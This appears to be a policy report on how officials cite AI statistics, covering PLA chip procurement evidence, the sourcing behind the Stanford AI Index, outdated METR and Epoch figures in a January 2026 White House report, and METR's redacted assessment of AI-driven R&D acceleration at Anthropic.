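The table's December 2024 entry follows Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), and its H20 entry follows IFP's *The H20 Problem*. The table shows what a congressional aide with only the public tool would have seen. It doesn't show that officials relied on stale figures, because they had other sources, including intelligence and the companies themselves. Shortly before the update, ETO told readers that the Explorer used industry data "from around 2021". CSET published the figures then, but most of them were two years older.

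### Selling the H200

CSET's position has hardened since 2022, when *Silicon Twist* said that whether and how to manage the PLA's access to chips involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". In February 2026, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* said procurement evidence suggested that relaxing controls would help China build military AI. Ahead of a House hearing in April, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick, argued that inaction "risks far graver consequences" than the costs to industry.

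In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were under export control, and a July 2024 request for supercomputer time specified Nvidia processors. McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) found the same pattern in more than 3,800 procurement records analysed for the data company WireScreen. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, those records contain 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800.

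A request is weaker evidence than a contract that the PLA has a working chip, and McFaul and Bresnick say their records don't let them assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. The records therefore can't be used to compare the harm of selling chips with the harm of not selling them. Their better argument hardly depends on military purchases. The PLA has asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so anything that slows the civilian laboratories will also slow the PLA. The weakness in this argument is that the PLA could also download an American open-weight model, which no limit on chip sales would prevent.

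The evidence did not stop the Trump administration from relaxing the controls. On 3 December 2025 The Hill published CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, an op-ed by the same two analysts that argued against doing so. That month the administration opened the way for licences to sell the H200 to China. The rule limits exports to half of sales to US customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by IAPS, a think tank that opposes the sales, puts the cap at about 890,000 chips, roughly 9,000 times the number in Silicon Twist. IAPS argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips once they are in China, much as CSET had argued about intermediaries in 2022. The administration kept some controls, and in 2026 it clarified that companies need a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese firms anywhere in the world, according to The New York Times'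 *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*.

Some supporters of sales also hope to keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains, while opponents reply that sales would fill a gap in China's own supply. The older data can't settle this dispute, which depends on how good and how plentiful Chinese chips have become. In 2020 CSET found no PLA orders for Chinese chips. A Jamestown Foundation analyst who read several hundred tenders told Reuters that by 2025 the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's. Reuters found mentions of Huawei chips in PLA-linked notices and patents but couldn't confirm the shift, The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported. Restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through universities and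 Southeast Asian middlemen, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade.

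## The Stanford AI Index as a default reference

The AI Index mostly compiles other organisations' figures, whereas CSET's analysts gathered the Chinese procurement notices themselves. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition, with nine chapters and more than 400 pages. Its editors thank seven organisations for data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. They also use published figures from others, such as Microsoft and the International Federation of Robotics.

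| Figure in the 2026 edition | Supplier | What the supplier counts | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $344.7 billion of private AI investment worldwide | Quid | Money raised by companies that mention AI in their descriptions or on their websites | 2025 |
| 59 notable US models | Epoch AI | Models that meet Epoch's criteria | 2025 releases, copied on 22 April 2026 |
| 88% of organisations use AI | McKinsey | Answers to an online survey | June and July 2025 |
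| 28.3% of people in the US use AI | Microsoft | Usage data from its own products and services | Second half of 2025 |
| 2.6% of US job postings require AI skills | Lightcast | Online postings that mention any of over 300 skills | 2025 |
| 4.66 million industrial robots in operation | International Federation of Robotics | Robots installed in industry | 2024 |

Each supplier has its own definition of AI, and some are broad. Lightcast's list of AI skills includes "Amazon Alexa" and "Interactive Kiosk", so a job maintaining ticket machines could count as an AI job.

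The Index's staff also do some of the counting themselves. They searched a database of scientific papers and found about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The edition's other main findings include a lead of only 2.7% for the best American model over the best Chinese one in March 2026, and a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 to 362. The incident count is hard to interpret because it rises both when AI causes more harm and when more people report harm.

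### How the chapters come together

A small team at Stanford produces the AI Index under an 18-member steering committee. Most members are academics, but some have posts at AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. Each chapter lists people who contributed data, analysis, advice or commentary, without distinguishing those who supplied a figure from anyone who checked it. For example, four of the McKinsey staff who provided survey data are also listed as contributors to the economy chapter, which reports the survey. Quid and Lightcast prepared the appendix's descriptions of their own methods. As suppliers, they are well placed to explain their data, but their descriptions aren't an independent check on it.

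Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page describes its data as "rigorously vetted", but the report's appendix says the editors assume that the benchmark scores companies report are accurate. In the introduction, they also warn that independent testing doesn't always confirm what developers report. Officials should therefore treat a company's benchmark score in the Index as the company's own claim.

The investment figures need similar care. Quid searches the descriptions and websites of more than eight million companies for terms such as "AI" and "machine learning", and takes funding data from two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. This method presumably counts all the money a company raises, even if only part of its business is AI. The stated dates are also slightly inconsistent. The economy chapter covers companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, while the appendix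 gives the period as January 2015 to December 2025 and describes it as ten years, although it is 11.

The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment that Quid found in China from 2013 to 2025. Stanford HAI warns that the US-China comparison probably understates Chinese spending, but an official who copies only the "23 times" figure leaves out that warning.

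### 78% of organisations and 10% of firms

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used the Index to show how quickly businesses were taking up AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* reports that the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% in 2023 to 78% in 2024. The next sentence, which begins "In particular", puts the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services at about 10% in September 2025. The two figures come from separate surveys of different groups, but "In particular" suggests that the 10% is a subset of the 78%.

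The footnote for the 78% figure cites Stanford, but the number comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which asks people whether their organisation uses AI in at least one business function. The 10% figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks firms about using AI to produce goods and services.

Timing can't explain the gap, because the lower figure is more recent. Geography can't explain it either. McKinsey surveys the whole world and the Census Bureau only the United States, but McKinsey's 2024 figure for North America was 82%, which makes the gap slightly wider.

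Company size explains much more. According to Stanford HAI, McKinsey's next survey, which produced the 88% for 2025, had 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, and 38% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Few firms in any economy are that large, and a simple share of firms counts every firm equally, whatever its size.

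An invented example shows how much the mix of survey respondents can matter. Suppose an economy has 20 large firms, 90% of which use AI, and 980 small ones, 8% of which do. Just under 10% of all firms then use AI. If 38% of a survey's respondents work for the large firms and the rest work for the small ones, the survey would produce a figure of about 39%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys ask and who chooses to answer. A firm whose personnel department drafts letters with a chatbot uses AI in one business function, so it counts towards McKinsey's figure. The same firm could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI to produce anything. People who agree to fill in a consulting firm's survey about AI may also be more interested in AI than most.

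The Census figure better measures how many American businesses use AI in what they produce. McKinsey's figure is more informative about large companies, though Stanford HAI advises readers to treat its survey data as "directional rather than comprehensive".

The 2026 AI Index itself makes a similar mistake. One of its 15 main takeaways is that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. The next sentence ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%. The 53% comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, though readers will probably take it for a world average that the United States falls well below. The 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate from its usage data. Elsewhere, the Index reports that 56% of American adults use generative AI. An official could therefore cite the same report for a U.S. figure of 28%, 53% or 56%.

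### Why a country's rank depends on the weights

Stanford also ranks the AI ecosystems of 36 countries in its online Global AI Vibrancy Tool. When the 2026 AI Index came out, Stanford HAI had not yet updated the tool and planned to do so at the end of the year. A rank from the tool can therefore be based on older data than the latest report.

To rank countries on AI as a whole, somebody has to combine quantities as different as dollars, models and users. A common method is to express each quantity as a share of the highest value and then take a weighted average:

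$$S = 100\left(w_I\frac{I}{I_{max}} + w_M\frac{M}{M_{max}} + w_U\frac{U}{U_{max}}\right)$$

In this example, *I* is private AI investment, *M* is the number of notable models, *U* is the share of people who use AI, and the weights *w* add up to one. The scores below use 2025 figures from the Index for five countries. They illustrate how the weights affect the scores and are not the tool's own results.

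| Country | Equal weights | 45% investment, 45% models, 10% use | 10% investment, 10% models, 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.2 (1st) | 94.6 (1st) | 57.2 (3rd) |
| Singapore | 34.1 (2nd) | 11.0 (3rd) | 80.2 (1st) |
| France | 25.2 (3rd) | 8.7 (4th) | 58.1 (2nd) |
| United Kingdom | 22.5 (4th) | 8.1 (5th) | 51.5 (4th) |
| South Korea | 21.5 (5th) | 11.4 (2nd) | 41.7 (5th) |

If use counts for most of the score, South Korea moves from fifth to second and the United States drops to third. South Korea doesn't need to build any new models to rise. The right weights depend on whether a government cares more about developing AI or about using it.

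The United States' large lead also pushes the other countries' scores close together. British companies raised more than three times as much as South Korean ones, but on a scale where the United States scores 100 for investment, Britain scores 2.1 and South Korea 0.6. Small differences in other indicators then decide the order, so moving up a place or two may mean very little.

A ranking on a single indicator doesn't depend on how indicators are weighted, but it can still be unstable. Sweden ranked fourth in the world for private AI investment in 2024, according to the Index data that the Council of Economic Advisers used. In 2025 it ranked fifteenth, with just under $1 billion. In a small country, one or two large funding rounds can determine the annual total.

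### What governments claim when they cite their rank

The same White House paper concludes that "the U.S. ranks first in most metrics", with China second and the European Union third. This is true of many totals, such as private investment ($109 billion in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China), but less so of measures that adjust for a country's size. In the paper's figures, the United States ranked fourth in research and development spending as a share of GDP in 2022, behind Israel, South Korea and Taiwan.

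The claim is weakest for adoption. The paper's section on adoption opens with the American share of the world's AI computing capacity, about 74%, which measures where the chips are rather than who uses them. According to the chart's note, the underlying dataset covers only about 10% to 20% of that capacity. Further down, the Council of Economic Advisers reports that Israel and Singapore use the Claude chatbot most per person. Three months after the paper, the 2026 Index ranked the United States 24th for the share of people who use AI.

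Other governments could choose their indicators in the same way. These are the places of Britain and India in the 2026 edition.

| Indicator for 2025 | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | 3rd, $5.9 billion | 6th, $4.1 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies | 2nd, 172 | 4th, 108 |
| Share of people who use AI | 9th, 38.9% | Outside the top 30 |

A British minister could accurately say that the country ranks second in the world for new AI companies, just ahead of China, but the United States had 1,953 of them, more than 11 times as many as Britain. The edition also lists only one notable British model in 2025, compared with eight from South Korea. India's fourth place for new companies shows that its entrepreneurs are active, but not that its people use AI much. Before citing a rank, an official should check what it counts, whether it adjusts for population, and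 how far the country is from those ranked just above and below it.

### One dataset, several citations

The Index takes its counts of notable models, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two sources doesn't confirm the counts. If Epoch's staff overlooked some Chinese models, both sources would contain the same error.

Readers can easily miss that two sources both rely on Epoch's data, because the sources often select different systems from it and report different totals. The Council of Economic Advisers credits the United States with 154 of the world's 331 large-scale AI systems in 2024. It took these figures from Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global issues, which got them from Epoch. The figures cover all systems since 2017 above a certain amount of training compute, while the Index counts notable models released in a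 single year.

The Index also counts a model once for every country where at least one of its authors works, so its country totals for 2025 add up to 107 models, although only 102 came out. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch keeps adding older models, and that totals for past years may not match those in earlier editions. Anyone showing a trend should therefore take all the years from one edition.

The White House paper contains a clearer case. It puts private AI investment in the United States in 2024 at $94 billion on one page and $109 billion on another. Both figures originated with Quid, but the lower one came through Our World in Data and the higher one through the Index. The chart with the lower figure also lists the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes price data, as a source, so the $94 billion is probably the same amount adjusted for inflation. The higher figure is 16% larger,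 which is about how much American consumer prices rose from 2021 to 2024.

The paper probably uses Quid's data a third time when it cites a Federal Reserve note for cumulative American investment of more than $470 billion from 2013 to 2024. The 2026 Index gives $757.3 billion for 2013 to 2025 and $285.9 billion for 2025 alone, which leaves $471.4 billion for 2013 to 2024. The paper's footnotes cite Our World in Data, Stanford and the Federal Reserve in support of America's lead in investment, but all three very likely rely on Quid's search.

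The Index prints the supplier's name under each chart, so officials can usually find out in a minute who supplied a figure. They should cite the supplier along with the Index, for example "McKinsey survey, 2024, in the AI Index 2025". Readers could then easily see when two citations share a supplier, or when a figure comes from a consulting firm's survey.

### Why officials use it anyway

The Index is well regarded by the people officials listen to. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* calls it "widely considered the most comprehensive, independent snapshot" of AI. The Index is free and covers investment, jobs, research and public opinion in one document. Officials can cite a fixed version because each edition is dated.

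Stanford's name also reassures people. A minister's office is more likely to question a figure attributed to "a consulting firm's online survey" than the same figure attributed to "Stanford University".

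## Outdated figures in official documents: a White House report of January 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* includes many figures from other sources, among them the share of organisations that use AI. In it, the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House office that advises the president on the economy, asks whether AI will pull some countries ahead of others as the Industrial Revolution did. The report probably came out on 21 January 2026, because a file name inside the PDF is dated 20 January, a Tuesday, and the Council released the report on a Wednesday, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*.

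Epoch AI supplied data for eight of the report's 14 charts and METR for a ninth. The AI Index supplied several more figures, on investment, adoption and test scores. The Council writes that many of its metrics "are doubling every few months". Figures that change this quickly can be badly out of date within a year, and some of the figures the Council used already were.

### Seven claims and their age

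The ages in this table are calculated as of 21 January 2026. The doubling times in the fourth column come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which appeared eight days after the report, but they are for the older series that the Council used.

| Claim in the report | Source and date | Age | Same series in January 2026 | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length is "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" | Kwa and colleagues, 19 March 2025 | 10 months | 196 days since 2019, 109 days since 2024 | 196.5 days since 2019, 89 days since 2024 |
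| Agents are "currently unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves" | Kwa and colleagues, 19 March 2025 | 10 months | Longest 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes | At least 16 hours (May 2026) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours (chart) | METR, 19 December 2025 | 1 month | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes (29 January 2026) |
| Training compute has grown "about 4-fold per year" since 2010 | Epoch AI, 28 May 2024 | 20 months | About fourfold | No rate that covers 2026 |
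| Prices are falling "at least 9x per year, and up to 900x" | Epoch AI, 12 March 2025 | 10 months | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold | Same range |
| 78% of organisations used AI in 2024 | AI Index, April 2025 | 9 months | 78% | 88% for 2025 |
| US private AI investment was $109 billion in 2024 | AI Index, April 2025 | 9 months | $109 billion | $285.9 billion for 2025 |

The age of a source is a poor guide to whether its figure is out of date. The oldest source in the table, Epoch's post on training compute, has held up well because its figure is a growth rate, which stays right for as long as the trend continues. A level goes out of date even when nothing unexpected happens. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, then *a* days after somebody copies a value, the true value is larger by a factor of:

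$$2^{a/d}$$

At a doubling time of 109 days, the true value is 9% higher after two weeks, 78% higher after three months and about seven times as high after ten months.

The Council dated some of its figures well. It cites Epoch's database of AI models as of 6 January 2026, so readers can tell which version of the data the chart of training compute uses. It also gives fixed periods for the 2.4-fold annual growth in training costs ("from 2016 to 2024") and the jump on a coding benchmark from 4% to 72% (between 2023 and 2024), so neither statement can become false with time.

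The database also shows that the Council's figure of fourfold annual growth is a little low. The Council reports that training compute has risen more than a billionfold since 2012. A billionfold increase over 13 years takes about 4.9-fold annual growth, while fourfold growth would give only a 67-millionfold increase. The title of Epoch's 2024 post gives a range of "4-5x per year", and the Council kept only the lower end.

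### Seven months in the text, five hours in the chart

The sentence on task length comes from METR's launch post, in which Kwa and colleagues used "the past 6 years" to mean 2019 to early 2025. By January 2026 the series was nearly seven years long, so the Council's use of the phrase shifted the period forward without adding the new data. On the next page, the Council printed a METR chart that runs to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

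The chart makes it possible to test the sentence. The leading model at the time of the launch post was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5. METR put its horizon at 56 minutes. A doubling time of seven months therefore predicts:

$$56 \times 2^{9/7} \approx 137 \text{ minutes}$$

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, as in the Council's text | 2 hours 17 minutes |
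| Doubling every 109 days, METR's fit since 2024 | 5 hours 18 minutes |
| One to four doublings a year, the range in METR's launch post | 1 hour 34 minutes to 7 hours 28 minutes |
| METR's value for Opus 4.5, as in the Council's chart | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The plotted value is more than twice what the text implies. To rise from 56 minutes to 289 in nine months, the horizon had to double every four months, or slightly faster. The 109-day rate comes much closer to the plotted value, but METR had already included Opus 4.5 when it fitted that line, so it isn't a forecast.

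Seven months was still a fair estimate of the doubling time over the whole series. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings in 81 months, or one every 6.2 months. METR's fitted value was 196 days, which it still rounded to seven months on 29 January. A single model is also weak evidence against a trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 started at less than two hours, so it included the 137 minutes.

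The Council erred in using a long-run average to describe the current pace. Kwa and colleagues, whose work it cited, had warned about this in their launch post. They wrote that there were reasons to trust recent data more than data from before 2024, and that a trend from 2024 and 2025 alone would bring forward the forecast for month-long tasks by about two and a half years. The conference version, available by December 2025, includes the warning in the same sentence as the seven-month figure: "though the trend may have accelerated since 2024" (Kwa and colleagues). Citing that version would have given the Council a newer, peer-reviewed source that included the missing qualification.

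The chart also includes details that the sentence in the text omits. Its title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate, and its axis shows that the hours refer to a human engineer's time. But the chart has no confidence intervals, and the line below it credits METR without a date or version.

### What "currently" meant

The Council's judgement of AI agents also came from March 2025. Kwa and colleagues had written in a post that month that the best agents were "not currently able to carry out substantive projects by themselves". Ten months later, the Council wrote that agents are "currently unable" to do so, citing the post in a footnote.

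The Council made one substantive change. METR wrote that agents could not "reliably handle" low-skill computer work such as that of a remote executive assistant. The Council wrote that agents cannot "fully substitute" for such an assistant. This is a safer claim, because a system could do most of an assistant's work reliably and still not replace the assistant.

The sentence may well have been true in January 2026, since real projects are messier than METR's tasks, as Naam points out. But METR's judgement in March 2025 can't show what agents could do then, because it was about models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was a fifth of the highest one in the Council's chart. The Council could have fixed the problem by adding "In March 2025, METR judged that".

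Both METR passages make progress look slower than it was, even though the Council was arguing that AI is changing extremely fast. Newer evidence would have helped its case, so the outdated figures are more likely due to carelessness than to selective quotation.

### Prices fall for a level of performance

The price claim was less out of date, but the Council also misread Epoch AI's finding. It writes that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year "depending on the model", whereas Epoch AI reports that the rate depends on "the performance milestone".

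Epoch chose a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. It then listed each new model that matched the score at a lower price than any before it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices. The list for GPT-4's science score starts with GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and ends with Microsoft's Phi 4, at 12 cents in December 2024, with models from Mistral, Anthropic and Google in between. Epoch calculates that the price fell 40-fold a year, but a customer had to keep switching suppliers to get that reduction.

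The same data show much smaller price drops for individual models. GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 in just over nine months, or about fourfold a year. Llama 2-7B fell from 20 cents to 13 in four and a half months, or about threefold a year. Both rates are well below the Council's "at least 9x". An official who used the Council's figure to budget for a particular model would expect larger savings than Epoch reported.

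The 900 figure is less reliable than the rest of the range. The fitted prices in Epoch's table suggest that it comes from four models that matched GPT-4o's science score between May and December 2024. Over those seven months the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and extending the fitted line to a full year gives roughly 900-fold. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. The Council left out this warning, the median of 50, and the period, which Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives as April 2023 to March 2025.

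The fall can also be slower than ninefold a year, depending on how it is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025), published two months before the Council's report, cites a study in which the cost of solving problems from one mathematics contest fell 3.23-fold a year. The paper correctly describes Epoch's range as "depending on the performance level", but rounds it to between 10 and 1,000.

Epoch also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They use many more tokens, so their price per token is hard to compare with that of other models. A customer who switches to a reasoning model can therefore pay less per token and still get a larger bill.

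The correct reading was available in the Council's own footnote, since Epoch's title for the piece ends with the words "unequally across tasks".

### How the figures went out of date

The time it takes to draft and clear a government report seems to explain only part of why the text contained an outdated number. The Council's footnotes cite Census Bureau data from 4 December, economic data from 23 December and Epoch's database from 6 January. The METR chart can't be older than 19 December, the day METR added Opus 4.5. Staff were therefore still updating charts in the last weeks before release, and they seem to have updated the METR chart without checking the paragraph above it.

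Citing a launch post contributed more to the outdated figures than slow clearance did. The post that announces a measurement is easy to find and explains the idea, so people keep citing it long after its numbers are out of date. The Council's link to METR's post contains a tracking code of the kind marketing software adds to links in emails, so someone on the staff, or someone who passed them the link, probably found the post through a newsletter.

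METR had not made its current figures very visible when the Council's report came out. On 6 February 2026, 16 days after the report, METR launched its first permanent page for them, with a log of updates, so the same mistake would be less excusable today.

Some sources also change without notice. The Council gives the US unemployment rate for December 2025 as 4.4% and cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics release of 20 November, which can't have contained a figure for December. The Bureau puts each new release at the same web address, so the staff presumably updated the number and forgot the date. Readers can guess what happened because the dates are impossible, but if the staff had cited an old figure from a page that had since changed, nobody would notice until they tried to check it.

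METR's launch post has a discrepancy of this kind. In the copy of the summary that Ben_West (2025), in *METR*, posted on a forum on the day of the launch, METR predicts that AI agents will do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under a decade". In the version on METR's newsletter site, dated the same day, Kwa and colleagues write "in under five years". METR may have changed the wording later or published two versions from the start. The Council didn't use the prediction, but a minister who cites the post by its correct title and date could leave readers unsure which forecast he meant.

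In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, even a METR employee writes that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The old trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and METR recorded at least 16 hours in May. Readers can't reasonably expect a government report to contain the newest value on the day they read it, but officials can state how old each value is.

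### Dates and versions in official documents

The UK's AI Security Institute handled this better in its post on cyberattacks, which gave the old and new estimates of the doubling time with their dates, so readers could see how quickly the figure had changed. The International AI Safety Report took the simpler step of stating a cut-off date for its evidence, so readers could work out why its figures for current models were too low. The Council of Economic Advisers gave no cut-off date in its report and put neither a version number nor a revision note on the report's web page. The only sign of a version is the file name in the PDF, which ends in "2026-01-20_new".

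METR's own page is a good model for officials who want to keep a document current, because it labels the two series Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and lists 17 dated updates. The log is less helpful about corrections. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR reports fixing a mistake that affected its measurements, but not which values changed or by how much. The January announcement was clearer because it showed the old and new horizons side by side.

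METR's ready-made citations are not enough for a government document, because officials need to identify the specific figure they are using. The citation for Kinniment and colleagues identifies the post by author, title, year and month, but omits the version of the task suite.

| What a reader needs | In the Council's text on task length | What the Council could have written |
|---|---|---|
| Series and version | "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" | METR, Time Horizon 1.0 |
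| Date of the value | 19 March 2025, in a footnote | Opus 4.5, added 19 December 2025 |
| Period of the trend | "The past 6 years" | Models released from 2019 to early 2025 |
| What the figure measures | Length of tasks | Human time for software tasks, at 50% success |
| Uncertainty | None | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

An archived copy of the page would protect against changes at the source, and would take a civil servant about a minute to make.

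The most important details about a figure belong in the same sentence as the figure, because readers often skip the notes. Nextgov repeated the Council's investment figure with its year, 2024, and the American share of AI computing capacity with "as of May 2025". The Council had put both dates in the sentences that gave the figures. It put the warning that the data cover only a small part of AI computing capacity in a note under a chart, and Nextgov left the warning out.

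The White House report could have covered task length in two sentences: "METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By December 2025, its estimate for the leading model was nearly five hours of human work, with a range of about two to 20 hours."

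## METR's redacted report on Anthropic and the UK Parliament's request

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because it used AI in its own research and development (R&D). Anthropic had the right to redact the text and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Three weeks later, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked to see the removed evidence.

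### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them internal data on training, computing, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

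METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, and a government that plans its rules around the earlier pace of progress would have less time than it expects.

### Where the 1.9 comes from

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

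$$R = \frac{b_{after}}{b_{before}}$$

Here *b* is the slope of the trend line, in index points per year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart for the forum LessWrong and reported that the recent line rises by about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 therefore implies about 15 points a year before October 2025, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

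The last column below is 24 months divided by the ratio.

| Basis of the estimate | Ratio to the earlier rate | Months for what used to take two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 13 (9 to 16) |
| Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 8 to 22 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 12 (8 to 18) |

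METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The unreleased models rule out the explanation that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate, which would be a reasonable reading of the public models alone. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The difference matters to a regulator because a steeper slope keeps adding to the gain from a one-time jump.

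The ratio also depends on the index's scale. METR's public time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but an index point has no such unit, so "twice as fast" is accurate only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. The benchmarks also focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". It warns that this focus could make progress look faster than it is, but adds that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

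### A new acceleration or a late one

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The pseudonymous LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) suggested another explanation after METR's report came out. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning (training in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the results), but later. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because AI agents weren't good enough then.

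This is a serious alternative. It would help explain the 1.4, since the rate for all developers before October 2025 already includes OpenAI's faster progress. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Outsiders would need to know where Anthropic's recent gains in training methods came from to choose between the explanations, and Anthropic removed that kind of information.

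### How METR attributed the change to AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

Part of the argument is by elimination. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a large acceleration without faster growth in compute requires a large increase in some other input. Anthropic's use of AI is the obvious candidate, though employees told METR that AI still mostly assists researchers rather than doing research on its own.

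The employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

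METR had made similar objections in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing. In November, METR nevertheless listed interviews and surveys among the evidence that AI was doubling the pace of progress. The elimination argument is stronger than this testimony, but it only works if METR considered every other important cause, which readers can't check.

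Most of the METR staff who worked on the project came to think that a doubling was likely, but substantial uncertainty and disagreement remained, according to the opening of the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. They don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result, since thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

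### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

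*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the missing material includes signs of progress in algorithms, detailed analysis of what might hold development back, and forecasts of future models' results. Anthropic received the full text on 22 October, two weeks before publication.

The redacted analysis of obstacles to further AI progress is probably the greatest loss for officials. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and saw a substantial risk that progress will accelerate further. But its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Officials can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether more information would change it again.

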